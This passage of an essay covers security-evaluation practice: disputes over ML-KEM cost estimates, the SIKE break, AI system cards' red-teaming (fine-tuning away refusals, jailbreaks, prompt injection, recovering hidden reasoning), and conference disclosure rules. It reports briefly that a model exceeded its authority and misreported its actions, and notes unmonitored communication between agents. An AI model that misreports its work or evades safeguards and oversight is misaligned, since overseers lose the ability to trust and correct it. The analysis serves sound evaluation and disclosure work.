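Multiplying all the computing, 2¹²⁰, by the 2³⁰ for memory would instead give 2¹⁵⁰, which is a million times too high. Bernstein said that NIST's reasoning would similarly raise Kyber's estimate from 2¹⁵¹ to 2¹⁹¹. His own estimate including memory was 2¹⁵⁴. He considered this too close to 2¹⁴³, given how complicated and poorly tested the analyses were, and recommended that NIST drop ML-KEM-512.

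Ray Perlner replied for NIST in the same thread that the 151 and the 154 were not comparable, because the 151 includes the repeated sieving but not memory, and the 154 includes memory but not the repeated sieving. The right comparison for the 154 was the core-SVP figure of 118, which gives 36 bits for memory, close to NIST's 40. Perlner said that many of the factors missing from core-SVP also multiply the memory cost, because an attacker who repeats the sieve has to fetch the data again. Chris Peikert, another lattice cryptographer, agreed and said the accusation of a nonsensical multiplication was incorrect.

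NIST was right about the repetitions, so 154 is probably too low. The main disagreement is over how much of the 27.9 bits of work inside the sieve multiplies the memory cost. With the table's other rows and 36 bits for memory, the total is roughly 2¹⁶⁰ if none of it does and about 2¹⁸⁷ if all of it does. Perlner thought most of it would, but he admitted that NIST had not done the full analysis and did not defend 2¹⁹¹ as an accurate figure. He also thought that the memory cost in the NTRU Prime documents was probably somewhat high, and that an attacker could rearrange the sieve to fetch less data. If Matzov's claimed saving of about 14 bits is real, the lower total falls to near 2¹⁴³. NIST's conclusion was plausible, but the published figures did not establish a comfortable margin.

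In *Structure of memory access in sieving*, Bernstein later challenged another of NIST's premises, that sieving must fetch data from memory in no apparent order. He pointed to a blog post that gave a concrete way to make the access more orderly, so that it uses fewer resources.

John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, argued in the 2023 thread that the dispute hardly mattered in practice because both attacks are far from feasible. He added that the keys and messages of ML-KEM-512 leave more room in a single network packet than those of the next size up. NIST kept ML-KEM-512. Espitau and colleagues conclude that all three sizes meet or exceed their targets and that breaking even the smallest should be beyond "any conceivable adversary".

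A wider margin makes such disputes less important. The next size up, ML-KEM-768, has a core-SVP estimate about 63 bits higher and adds only 384 bytes to the public key and 320 to the encrypted message. A user worried about an error of 10 or 20 bits can choose it without waiting for researchers to agree on how to account for memory use.

### SIKE's estimates and a new attack

A wide margin against known attacks may not help against a new one. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, was based on a method called SIDH and advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. By the end of that month, Castryck and Decru had published a program that recovered SIKE's secret keys (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*).

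In slides for a later talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) list the attacks behind the earlier security estimates. The best general attack took about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where p is a large prime that sets the size of the system. For SIKEp434, p has 434 bits, so the attack would take about 2^108.5 steps. The table compares this with the new attack's running times on a single processor core.

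| Version | NIST security level | Old attack, steps as a power of 2 | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 108.5 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 125.8 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 152.5 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 187.8 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Moving from the smallest version to the largest multiplied the computation needed by 2⁷⁹ for the old attack, but by only 20 for the new one. According to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*, the processor was an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, an ordinary server chip. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes.

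In SIKE, a user's secret is a map from one elliptic curve to another. Bob publishes the curve where his map ends and where it sends two particular points, because Alice needs this information to calculate the shared key. The attacker guesses a small part of Bob's map, uses the published points to combine two curves into a single surface, and takes that surface through a long chain of steps. By a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, the surface splits into two curves at the end if the guess is correct, and it should almost never split if the guess is wrong.

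The attacker can therefore check a few digits of the key at a time. SIKEp434 keys have 137 digits in base 3, so there are about 2²¹⁷ possible keys. But the basic version of the attack needs only around 308 tests, because each correct guess settles part of the key.

Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE called $IKEp217. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the new program broke it in under five minutes. Such challenges encourage people to look for better attacks, but breaking a small version with an old attack shows only how much computation that attack takes.

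SIKE's estimates could have been correct for the attacks they covered, but they did not cover unknown attacks. Users can protect themselves against an unknown attack by combining two systems based on different mathematics. Espitau and colleagues discuss using ML-KEM together with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. ML-KEM is based on a problem that dates from 2005, six years before SIDH. Many people have failed to find a fast attack on it, which is a reason for more confidence in ML-KEM but does not rule out such an attack.

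### Could AI security use calculated costs?

AI researchers can already calculate what some attacks would cost to run, as in the earlier estimate for LiRA on a model with 70 billion parameters. But that estimate doesn't predict what the attack would find. A correct key search is certain to succeed if someone pays to run it, so researchers only need to calculate its cost. LiRA might identify many training texts or hardly any, and its results on small models do not show which.

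AI researchers could calculate how much computation an attack needs, instead of running it, only if the best attack stayed roughly the same from one target to the next. Cryptographers have such an attack for ML-KEM, and although they keep improving the details, Espitau and colleagues still used the core-SVP method in 2026. Researchers who test image classifiers or language models have to adapt their attacks to the particular mistakes in each defence, so nobody can write a formula in advance for the computation those attacks will need.

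They would also need a formula for how much work an attack takes, and it would have to stay accurate as systems grow. Password research comes closest, since Melicher and colleagues could estimate how many guesses an attacker would need to reach a password without listing every guess. But this works only for a guessing method that researchers already have. For language models, the query counts that Nasr and colleagues reported do not give a formula for predicting how many queries an attack on a new defence or a larger model would need.

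Language models also lack encryption's safety margin. An error of 16 bits in a lattice estimate matters little if the attack needs 2⁶⁰ times more computation than anyone can do. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 queries, fewer than 2¹⁰, and GCG uses 256,000, about 2¹⁸, so both attacks are well within a determined attacker's reach. An estimate of the cost of attacking a language model that is off by a factor of a thousand could be wrong about whether a student can afford the attack.

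## AI developers' safety reports: what was not tested before release

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a *system card*, also called a model card or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these reports as public documentation of a developer's safety testing. A card might cover whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how well the model's *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop users from getting such help, resist attack.

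A weak test of a model's abilities or safeguards makes release easier to justify, and the company running the tests wants to sell the model. It also has a release date to meet. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure. The company may also have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a full account of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it.

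### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Users can then train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI cannot take the model back. Testing only the released version therefore reveals little about the risk. gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after OpenAI retrained it, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

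Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this retraining before the release, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning, first to stop the model from refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a large computing budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars), but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. The seven figures are the assumed attacker's budget, not a report of OpenAI's spending.

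Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the others. It did no better than o3 on hacking puzzles, and in simulated computer networks every model failed every task unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

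Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, and they list stronger efforts that they did not make:

- Training on more data, and more varied data. Their cybersecurity set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- Better *scaffolding*, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and can pass parts of a task to other copies.
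- Adding specialist software or combining the model with others.
- More general training on text, including documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The missing scaffolding probably matters most for the cybersecurity result. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures there came from general problems that better scaffolding is meant to help with, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon. They tried three easier ways to improve the score, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

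Wallace and colleagues had a partial substitute for testing the extra general training. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but not o4-mini, another of its models. The two models did about equally well on biology tests when neither refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding biology text. But the comparison mainly concerns the amount of biology data, so it is weaker evidence about the most hazardous documents, which OpenAI had removed altogether.

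Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than the open-weight models already available. They retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, because they lacked the capacity to retrain every one. This biases the comparison against OpenAI, since an attacker could also improve the other models. The finding that the release added little biological risk is therefore more reliable than the finding that gpt-oss is below High, which a stronger attack could overturn.

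Wallace and colleagues left two rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, out of a further set of biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, because the models came out after that analysis was complete. This is a fair reason, and they included both models in OpenAI's own biology tests.

### What the reporting standards ask

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A reader gives a report one point for each item it satisfies, half a point for each item it partly satisfies, and no points for the rest.

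Several items help readers judge how hard the testers tried. A report should state:

- which version of the model the developer tested
- which safeguards were active during the test
- how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is
- what happened under alternative conditions
- how long the company had to interpret the results before release
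- what result would have contradicted its conclusions.

The item on active safeguards addresses the problem with the gpt-oss score of zero. McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies sometimes report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

STREAM asks a developer who doesn't compare the model with humans to explain why and to offer another comparison. It has no equivalent item for attacks, so a company could describe a weak test in full and get full marks without naming a stronger method it had considered and rejected. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed, because STREAM assesses only the reporting. They also say that the first version, which is meant for fixed sets of test questions, is not sufficient for *red-teaming*, in which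 testers act as attackers.

Government guidance deals with safeguards more directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles as a step-by-step plan. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is a natural place to explain why an attack was left out, because its author must support each claim with evidence. For example, if a developer claims that nobody can get past a filter in less than a week, readers can ask whether any tester spent that long trying.

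In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many more attacks on safeguards than the gpt-oss study, partly because people use Astra through OpenAI's own systems, where the company can add filters and monitoring. The table compares the two releases.

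| | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main attacks | Retraining to remove refusals and improve dangerous skills | Old jailbreaks and variations on them, automated searches for new ones, prompt injections |
| Effort | Simulated attacker with a budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated testing |
| Outsiders involved | SecureBio | SecureBio, Gray Swan and four private red-teaming organisations |
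| Stated gaps | Larger data sets, better scaffolding, more general training, retrained rivals | Computing used by the attacking models |
| Withheld | Details of the training, the retrained models | Parts of the safeguards report, biological attack scenarios |
| Reason for withholding | Risk of misuse | Risk of misuse |

The 200,000 hours are about 90 times the processor time that Luo and Han used for all their jailbreak experiments, although the processors may differ. They cover only the work of the model under attack, so the total is higher. But readers can't tell from computing time how many different ideas the attackers tried, or whether they were still finding new jailbreaks when they stopped. A graph of new successes against time, like the one that Hayes and colleagues published for reference models, would show both.

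OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, which real attackers can't. With this access, they found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop *exploits*, programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI says it has added countermeasures and is still testing them.

The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting the model to do something the company's policies forbid without impairing its ability to do the task well. The organisations could see when each stage of the safeguards blocked them, but OpenAI does not say whether they could read the model's reasoning or how many hours they spent. OpenAI's own team did find jailbreaks, so the organisations' failure is only modest evidence that none remain. However, they may have tested a version that OpenAI had already repaired.

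OpenAI has worked with these organisations on earlier releases. This helps them learn how the safeguards work, but a firm that hopes for repeat business also has a reason not to upset its client.

In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the share of harmless requests they let through fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that answers other than refusals vary in risk, so the remaining 17.1% were not all equally serious.

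For prompt injection, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of its automated indirect attacks, averaged over queries. An average per query can make a persistent attacker seem less dangerous than he is. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.0021 probability of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 19% after 100 attempts and 65% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are easier to attack than others and attackers learn from failure. Figures from Gray Swan, a security company, are easier to interpret because they account for repeated attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gray Swan took its 1,810 attacks from competitions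 held by April 2026, so they were probably not designed to beat Astra.

The card also discloses some things that OpenAI did not measure. Its section on unwanted communication between AI agents states that none of the measurements cover messages between agents working for the same user in the same program, although the company had noticed such behaviour in internal testing. A reader who plans to run several agents together can see that the reported results don't apply to that setup.

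### When a new model inherits old safeguards

Anthropic carries safeguards over from one model to the next. Anthropic (June 2026) reports internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. When the safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker who evaded detection would be using a more capable model than those scores suggest, so readers need to know how hard the red-teamers tried to evade detection.

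A month later, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, with one change. The UK AI Security Institute separately tested the new model's abilities in a simulated network, but such a test can't replace a test of the safeguards.

Reusing an old red-teaming result is reasonable for a filter that reads only the user's text, because the filter behaves the same way whichever model is behind it. Reuse is riskier for safeguards built into a model. OpenAI, for example, has to retrain one type of filter for each model because the filter reads activity inside the network. A company that relies on old results should say which safeguards it attacked again and which it did not.

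Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objected that the model was idle for eight hours of a 24-hour, $10,000 study. He argued that a competent user would have stepped in, so the failure is weak evidence of what such a user could achieve.

### Is a release date a good excuse?

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for leaving out a test when it comes from an AI company than when it comes from a student with a conference deadline. Competitors put pressure on the company, but it sets its own release date and can postpone it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how OpenAI dropped a release planned for October 2026 after internal tests found that the model sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done.

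A developer has a better excuse for not testing an attack when it learns of the attack late. The UK AI Security Institute lists the discovery of new ways to circumvent safeguards among the developments that can change what users get out of a model. A company can't test an attack before anyone has invented it, but it can run the attack after release and publish the result.

System cards are well suited to reporting attacks that appear after release because a company can revise them. OpenAI added a dated change log to the Astra card. Six days after publication, it expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, and it later corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. In a similar entry, OpenAI could report a new jailbreak, when it tried the attack and what happened.

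A later test can also show how an earlier release would have fared. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier conversation. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. But because OpenAI tested the old version too, its customers got a measure of how exposed they had been.

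According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 reports weaker resistance to jailbreaks than an earlier model had, and OpenAI then made the models refuse more high-risk requests. After a late change like this, a company should repeat the attacks that prompted it and say whether it also repeated the other attacks.

### What can stay secret

Some details of a test would help attackers directly. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the products' names because some systems might still be unpatched. This reason no longer applies once users have installed the patches, so a company can promise to publish the withheld details later. A detailed scenario for a biological attack stays dangerous, so a company has a good case for never publishing it.

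The same reasoning does not apply to how long testers worked, how many there were, what access they had or which general types of attack they skipped. Knowing that a red team spent two weeks on a filter would not enable anyone to build a weapon. Wallace and colleagues named the stronger methods they had not tried, described their own method only in outline and kept the retrained models private. They judged that the benefits of disclosing this much outweighed the risk.

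Naming an untested attack could show criminals where to start, which is a serious concern if the attack is specific and not yet public. In that case, the company can name only the broad category and give the details to an outside evaluator. If the attack is already in a published paper, criminals can read about it anyway, and leaving it out of the report mostly keeps customers and regulators uninformed.

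Evaluators have their own reason for secrecy, since a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to pass it. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only selected results. The institute could still say how long it tested, which version it tested and what access it had.

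STREAM offers developers a way to have a test checked without publishing its sensitive details. They can give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. OpenAI has done part of this for Astra. It says it shared its biological scenarios with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation, but it does not name them or quote their conclusions there.

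An outside evaluator's statement is useful only if it specifies what the evaluator checked. "We reviewed the safety testing" could mean that the evaluator only read a summary. A better statement would name the model version and say whether the evaluator saw the raw results or repeated any attacks. It would also say whether the developer had skipped an attack that the evaluator considered important, and whether the evaluator could publish a disagreement without the developer's permission. The evaluator can disclose all of this without revealing how to carry out an attack.

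A developer could also publish a hash of the confidential report on the day of release. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the contents of a long report. A regulator who later obtained the report could recompute the hash to check that nobody had changed the text since release. A matching hash would not prove that the tests took place as described, so an independent party would still have to observe or rerun some of them.

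## Conference rules, and what silence tells a reader

Researchers in security and machine learning publish mainly at conferences, whose organisers decide what a paper must contain. The organisers could require authors to name the relevant attacks they did not run. NeurIPS, ICLR and USENIX Security do not currently require this, though some of their rules come close. When a paper does not mention a strong attack, readers therefore have to work out why.

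### Sixteen questions at NeurIPS

NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or "n/a", and they can add a sentence or two of explanation to each answer. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the final paper. Authors may answer no if they give a good reason, for example that error bars would have taken too much computation. The organisers therefore already accept limited resources as a reason for leaving something out, as long as authors disclose it.

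In its guidance on the limitations question, NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section. Authors should point out strong assumptions and consider how far their claims reach, for instance if they used only a few data sets or runs. Omitted attacks would fit well here, but the guidance doesn't mention them. Authors who tested a defence with one weak attack could discuss only their choice of data sets and still truthfully answer yes.

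The question on computing resources covers the processor type, memory and time for each experiment, and an estimate of the total computation. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example because some experiments failed. This could alert a reader to unreported experiments, though authors need not say what they were. Authors who skipped an attack because it required too much computation do not have to estimate how much it would have needed.

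Reviewers can object to a broad claim that rests on a narrow test. NeurIPS tells them to consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. But reviewers first have to notice that an attack or rival is missing. One in five of the fuzzing papers left out a relevant tool, and all of those had passed review at leading conferences.

### Attacks too new to count

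Authors can't compare their work with a paper that appeared the night before the deadline, so conferences don't require comparisons with recent work. ICLR's guide for 2026 reviewers exempts papers published in the two months before the deadline of 24 September 2025, so authors did not have to compare their work with anything published on or after 24 July. The guide also exempts papers that had appeared only as preprints, however long ago, because nobody had formally reviewed them. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite such work if they know of it, but a missing comparison with it "cannot be a basis for rejection". The deadline for ICLR 2027 was 16 September 2026, so the same window would begin on 16 July.

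NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike. For 2026, it counts a paper as contemporaneous if it appeared online after 1 March 2026, and it will not reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper. It still expects authors to discuss contemporaneous work and run comparisons "to the degree feasible". A paper that influenced the submission counts as earlier work whatever its date.

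The two rules can lead to opposite results for the same attack. Suppose researchers posted an attack online in October 2024 and published it at a conference in August 2025. Researchers who submitted a defence to ICLR in September 2025 did not have to run the attack, although it had been online for eleven months. NeurIPS would give no exemption for an attack that had been online that long.

ICLR's rule saves authors from checking many unreviewed papers, some of which are wrong. But criminals can use an attack as soon as it appears online. The exemption limits what authors owe the conference and does not affect whether the defence works. Anyone considering the defence should also look for attacks that the authors were free to ignore.

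Authors often have time to deal with such an attack before publication. ICLR will send instructions for final versions of its 2027 papers in mid-February, five months after the deadline. Even authors who can't run a new attack in that time can add a sentence naming it.

### Code at USENIX Security

USENIX Security has stricter rules about code. Every paper submitted for 2027 must include an Open Science appendix. The appendix must either list the *artifacts* (the code, data, models and other material behind the results) and explain how to get them, or explain why the authors can't provide them. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload the material anonymously, and they may not change it after that. Acceptable reasons for withholding something from the public include licences, harm to people in a study and the risk that attackers would misuse it. Even then, USENIX wants reviewers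 to see the material if possible.

In 2026, USENIX said it would reject accepted papers whose authors did not share their material and had no satisfactory reason. A separate committee checks that any material that can be public is available. Papers that fail this check lose their acceptance, according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*. IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, only "strongly" encourages sharing for 2027.

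These rules make it easier for outsiders to run an attack that the authors left out. But USENIX checks whether the code works and reproduces the results only if the authors ask. Researchers who tried to rebuild published fuzzers found that public code can fail to run. USENIX Security has also stopped taking replication papers for 2027, so someone who reruns a published evaluation with a stronger attack will probably have to present the result as a new attack or as part of a wider study.

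USENIX requires authors to explain how their work relates to all other relevant work they know of, so they should at least cite a strong attack they have heard of, but they do not have to say whether they ran it. USENIX also requires papers on the security of machine learning to describe the attacker, the parts of the system under threat, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper can meet all these requirements and still test its defence only with weak attacks.

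USENIX thus makes authors explain missing code but not missing attacks. It could ask for both explanations in the same appendix. NeurIPS could add "a relevant attack that the authors did not run" to its examples of limitations. Either change would require authors to write a few sentences, with no extra computation. STREAM, the checklist for company safety reports, could add a similar item.

### What may a reviewer demand?

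A reviewer has good reasons to insist on the strongest attack. If authors claim that a defence stops all attacks of some kind, weaker attacks hardly test the claim. If the defence fails, the harm falls on its users, who usually can't test it themselves. An inflated score also misleads later researchers, who may use it as a baseline or abandon a better idea because it scores lower.

But a strict rule would keep some groups from publishing. At the processor speed assumed earlier, a group with eight processors would need about eight weeks to attack a billion-parameter language model using 128 reference models. If only large companies can meet the standard, they will propose and test most of the defences, and few outsiders will be able to check their work.

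Reviewers' late demands are harder to meet because authors have little time to respond. An attack that takes eight weeks would not fit in the response period at USENIX Security, ICLR or NeurIPS. USENIX Security gives authors one week in November 2026 to answer reviews of first-cycle papers, and ICLR gives them two weeks. NeurIPS lets authors describe new results in their replies, but they can't upload a revised paper, and reviewers still base their recommendations on the original. ICLR tells reviewers that any new experiments they request should be limited in scope and help confirm results already in the paper.

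Few omitted baselines need that much computing. Running a rival fuzzer, or an adaptive search against a language-model defence, takes far less, and authors can attack their own defence by hand with almost none. The few strong attacks that need a great deal of computing don't justify excusing all small groups from running the others.

Sometimes authors can run an expensive attack on a small sample. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million gradient calculations per image, or two billion for 1,000 images. Twenty images would take 40 million. If the defence really had 50% robust accuracy, the chance of the attack breaking 20 randomly chosen images out of 20 would be

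0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095,

or just under one in a million. Twenty images could therefore be enough to refute the claim. They are less useful for confirming it. If the attack failed on all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Running the reference-model attack on only a small sample of texts would save little compute, so a group would do better to train fewer models and publish the curve described earlier.

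When authors can't run an attack, a reviewer can fairly ask them to narrow the claim from "our defence is robust" to "our defence resists PGD and Square Attack", which takes no extra computing. ICLR tells reviewers that a paper doesn't need state-of-the-art results but asks them whether it supports its claims, and a modest claim with modest evidence can meet that test. USENIX Security can accept a paper on condition that the authors make changes, such as adding an "explicit discussion of limitations", so a reviewer there could require a paragraph about the missing attack.

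For a request to be fair, the reviewer should also name a specific attack, give a reason it might succeed where the others failed, and consider how much effort it would take. If the reviewer only asks for "stronger attacks", the researchers can't tell which attacks to run or when they have done enough.

### Why silence should look bad

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, separately argued that a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who keeps quiet about quality. Their argument also applies to researchers who have run a strong attack on their own defence and must decide whether to publish the result.

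Suppose the defence's robust accuracy under this attack can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, all equally likely. The authors can hide the result but can't falsify it, and they can publish it without extra effort or expense. Readers know the authors have a result.

1. If all authors kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 40%. Authors with 60% or 80% would do better by publishing.
2. Once they publish, silence means 0%, 20% or 40%, which averages 20%. Authors with 40% now do better by publishing too.
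3. Silence then means 0% or 20%, an average of 10%, so authors with 20% also publish.
4. Only authors with 0% have nothing to gain by publishing. Readers can take silence to mean 0%.

Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked perfectly, conferences would need no disclosure rule, because authors would disclose every result except the worst, and readers would infer the worst result from silence.

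Security papers often fail the condition that readers know a result exists, because many authors never ran the attack. Suppose that half of them did not, for reasons unrelated to how well their defence would have done, and that readers can't tell which half. Their defences would have averaged 40%. Authors who ran the attack and got 0% or 20%, a fifth of all authors, can now hide among them. A reader's best estimate for a silent paper is

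(0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 31%.

Authors with 40% still gain by publishing, but those with 20% now do better by staying silent. This hurts authors who couldn't run the attack, because readers estimate their defences at 31% instead of 40%. They would benefit from a believable way to say that they never ran it.

Disclosure may also hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. If reviewers reject papers that admit to leaving out an attack but don't notice when other papers do the same, authors are better off saying nothing. NeurIPS acknowledges that authors may fear this and says it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. NeurIPS also tells reviewers in its handbook that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for such honesty. Whether reviewers follow this advice matters more than its wording, because authors learn from the reviews they get.

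### Are readers sceptical enough?

The argument also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a two-player game. The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom describe, senders would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

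Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see, so senders often gained by withholding them. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate.

For example, suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and the others reveal their numbers. The hidden numbers then average 1.5. If a receiver guesses 2.5 when a sender stays silent, a sender with a 2 has gained by hiding it. If the receiver had guessed 1.5, that sender would have done better by showing the 2. More sceptical receivers would therefore have seen more numbers.

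Jin and colleagues add that receivers lacked scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback". Players who repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding can learn from it. Readers of security papers rarely get this feedback, because usually nobody later runs the missing attack. Researchers who break defences for a living get much more of it and are probably more sceptical than the average reader.

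Readers of a security paper have a harder task than the receivers in the game, who know that the sender has seen the number. A paper's readers don't know whether the authors ran the attack or have even heard of it. Any who haven't heard of it themselves won't notice that it is missing.

VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Conferences could help readers by asking every author whether the paper leaves out a relevant attack. Authors who had run an attack and omitted it because they disliked the result would then have to admit it or give a false answer, and a false answer is much harder to defend as an oversight than silence.

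### How much a reason is worth

In an invented example, 1,000 papers propose defences, and each could have included a certain strong attack that would break half of the defences. Authors report the attack in 90% of cases where the defence survives, but in only 20% where the defence breaks. Some of the silent authors ran the attack and hid the result, while others suspected what would happen and never ran it.

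| | Attack reported | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence survives | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Defence breaks | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| All papers | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Of the 450 silent papers, 400 have a defence that the attack would break. A reader who began at 50% should therefore raise the probability of a break to

400 / 450 ≈ 89%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of a break before the reader looks for the attack, and silence occurs with probability s when the defence would break and t when it would survive, the probability after a silence is

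p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · t).

Here p is 0.5, s is 0.8 and t is 0.1. The result depends heavily on the ratio of s to t, which is eight, and also on the starting point. A reader who first thought only 10% of such defences would break should raise that estimate to about 47%.

Now suppose that authors leave out the attack only because they lack the resources to run it, and that this happens for 60% of sound defences and 60% of broken ones. The attack is then missing from 300 papers with sound defences and 300 with broken ones, so a paper that omits it still has a 50% chance of having a broken defence. The omission is no longer grounds for suspicion, because it is equally common in both groups.

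Readers can't always trust the reason, however. Return to the first example, but suppose that 200 of the 1,000 papers come from groups that really can't afford the attack, half of them with sound defences. The other 800 authors behave as before, so 40 with sound defences and 320 with broken ones do not report the attack. If half of these silent authors falsely blame the cost, the papers that plead poverty include

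- 100 + 20 = 120 sound defences
- 100 + 160 = 260 broken ones.

The probability of a break is then 260 / 380, or about 68%. That is lower than for papers that give no reason, but other groups' false excuses still hurt the groups that told the truth.

Researchers can protect themselves by giving a reason that readers can check. If a paper states that the attack needs 128 reference models, that each would take 80 processor-hours, and that the whole project used 600 processor-hours, readers can work out that the attack would have taken about 17 times the project's computing. "Too expensive" is hard to judge without such figures. Answers to the NeurIPS question on computing resources already give readers the project's total. The same arithmetic exposes weak excuses, as it did for EZ-MIA.

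The reason for leaving out an attack must also be independent of the result. The cost of training reference models usually depends on the size of the model and the number of texts, which the authors know before they attack anything. The publication date of a new attack is independent too, and anyone can look it up. "We stopped because the early results were unstable" is not an independent reason, because the authors had already seen some results. Authors can also rule an attack out of their threat model after finding that it works. Readers might catch this if the abstract claims protection against attackers whom a later page excludes.

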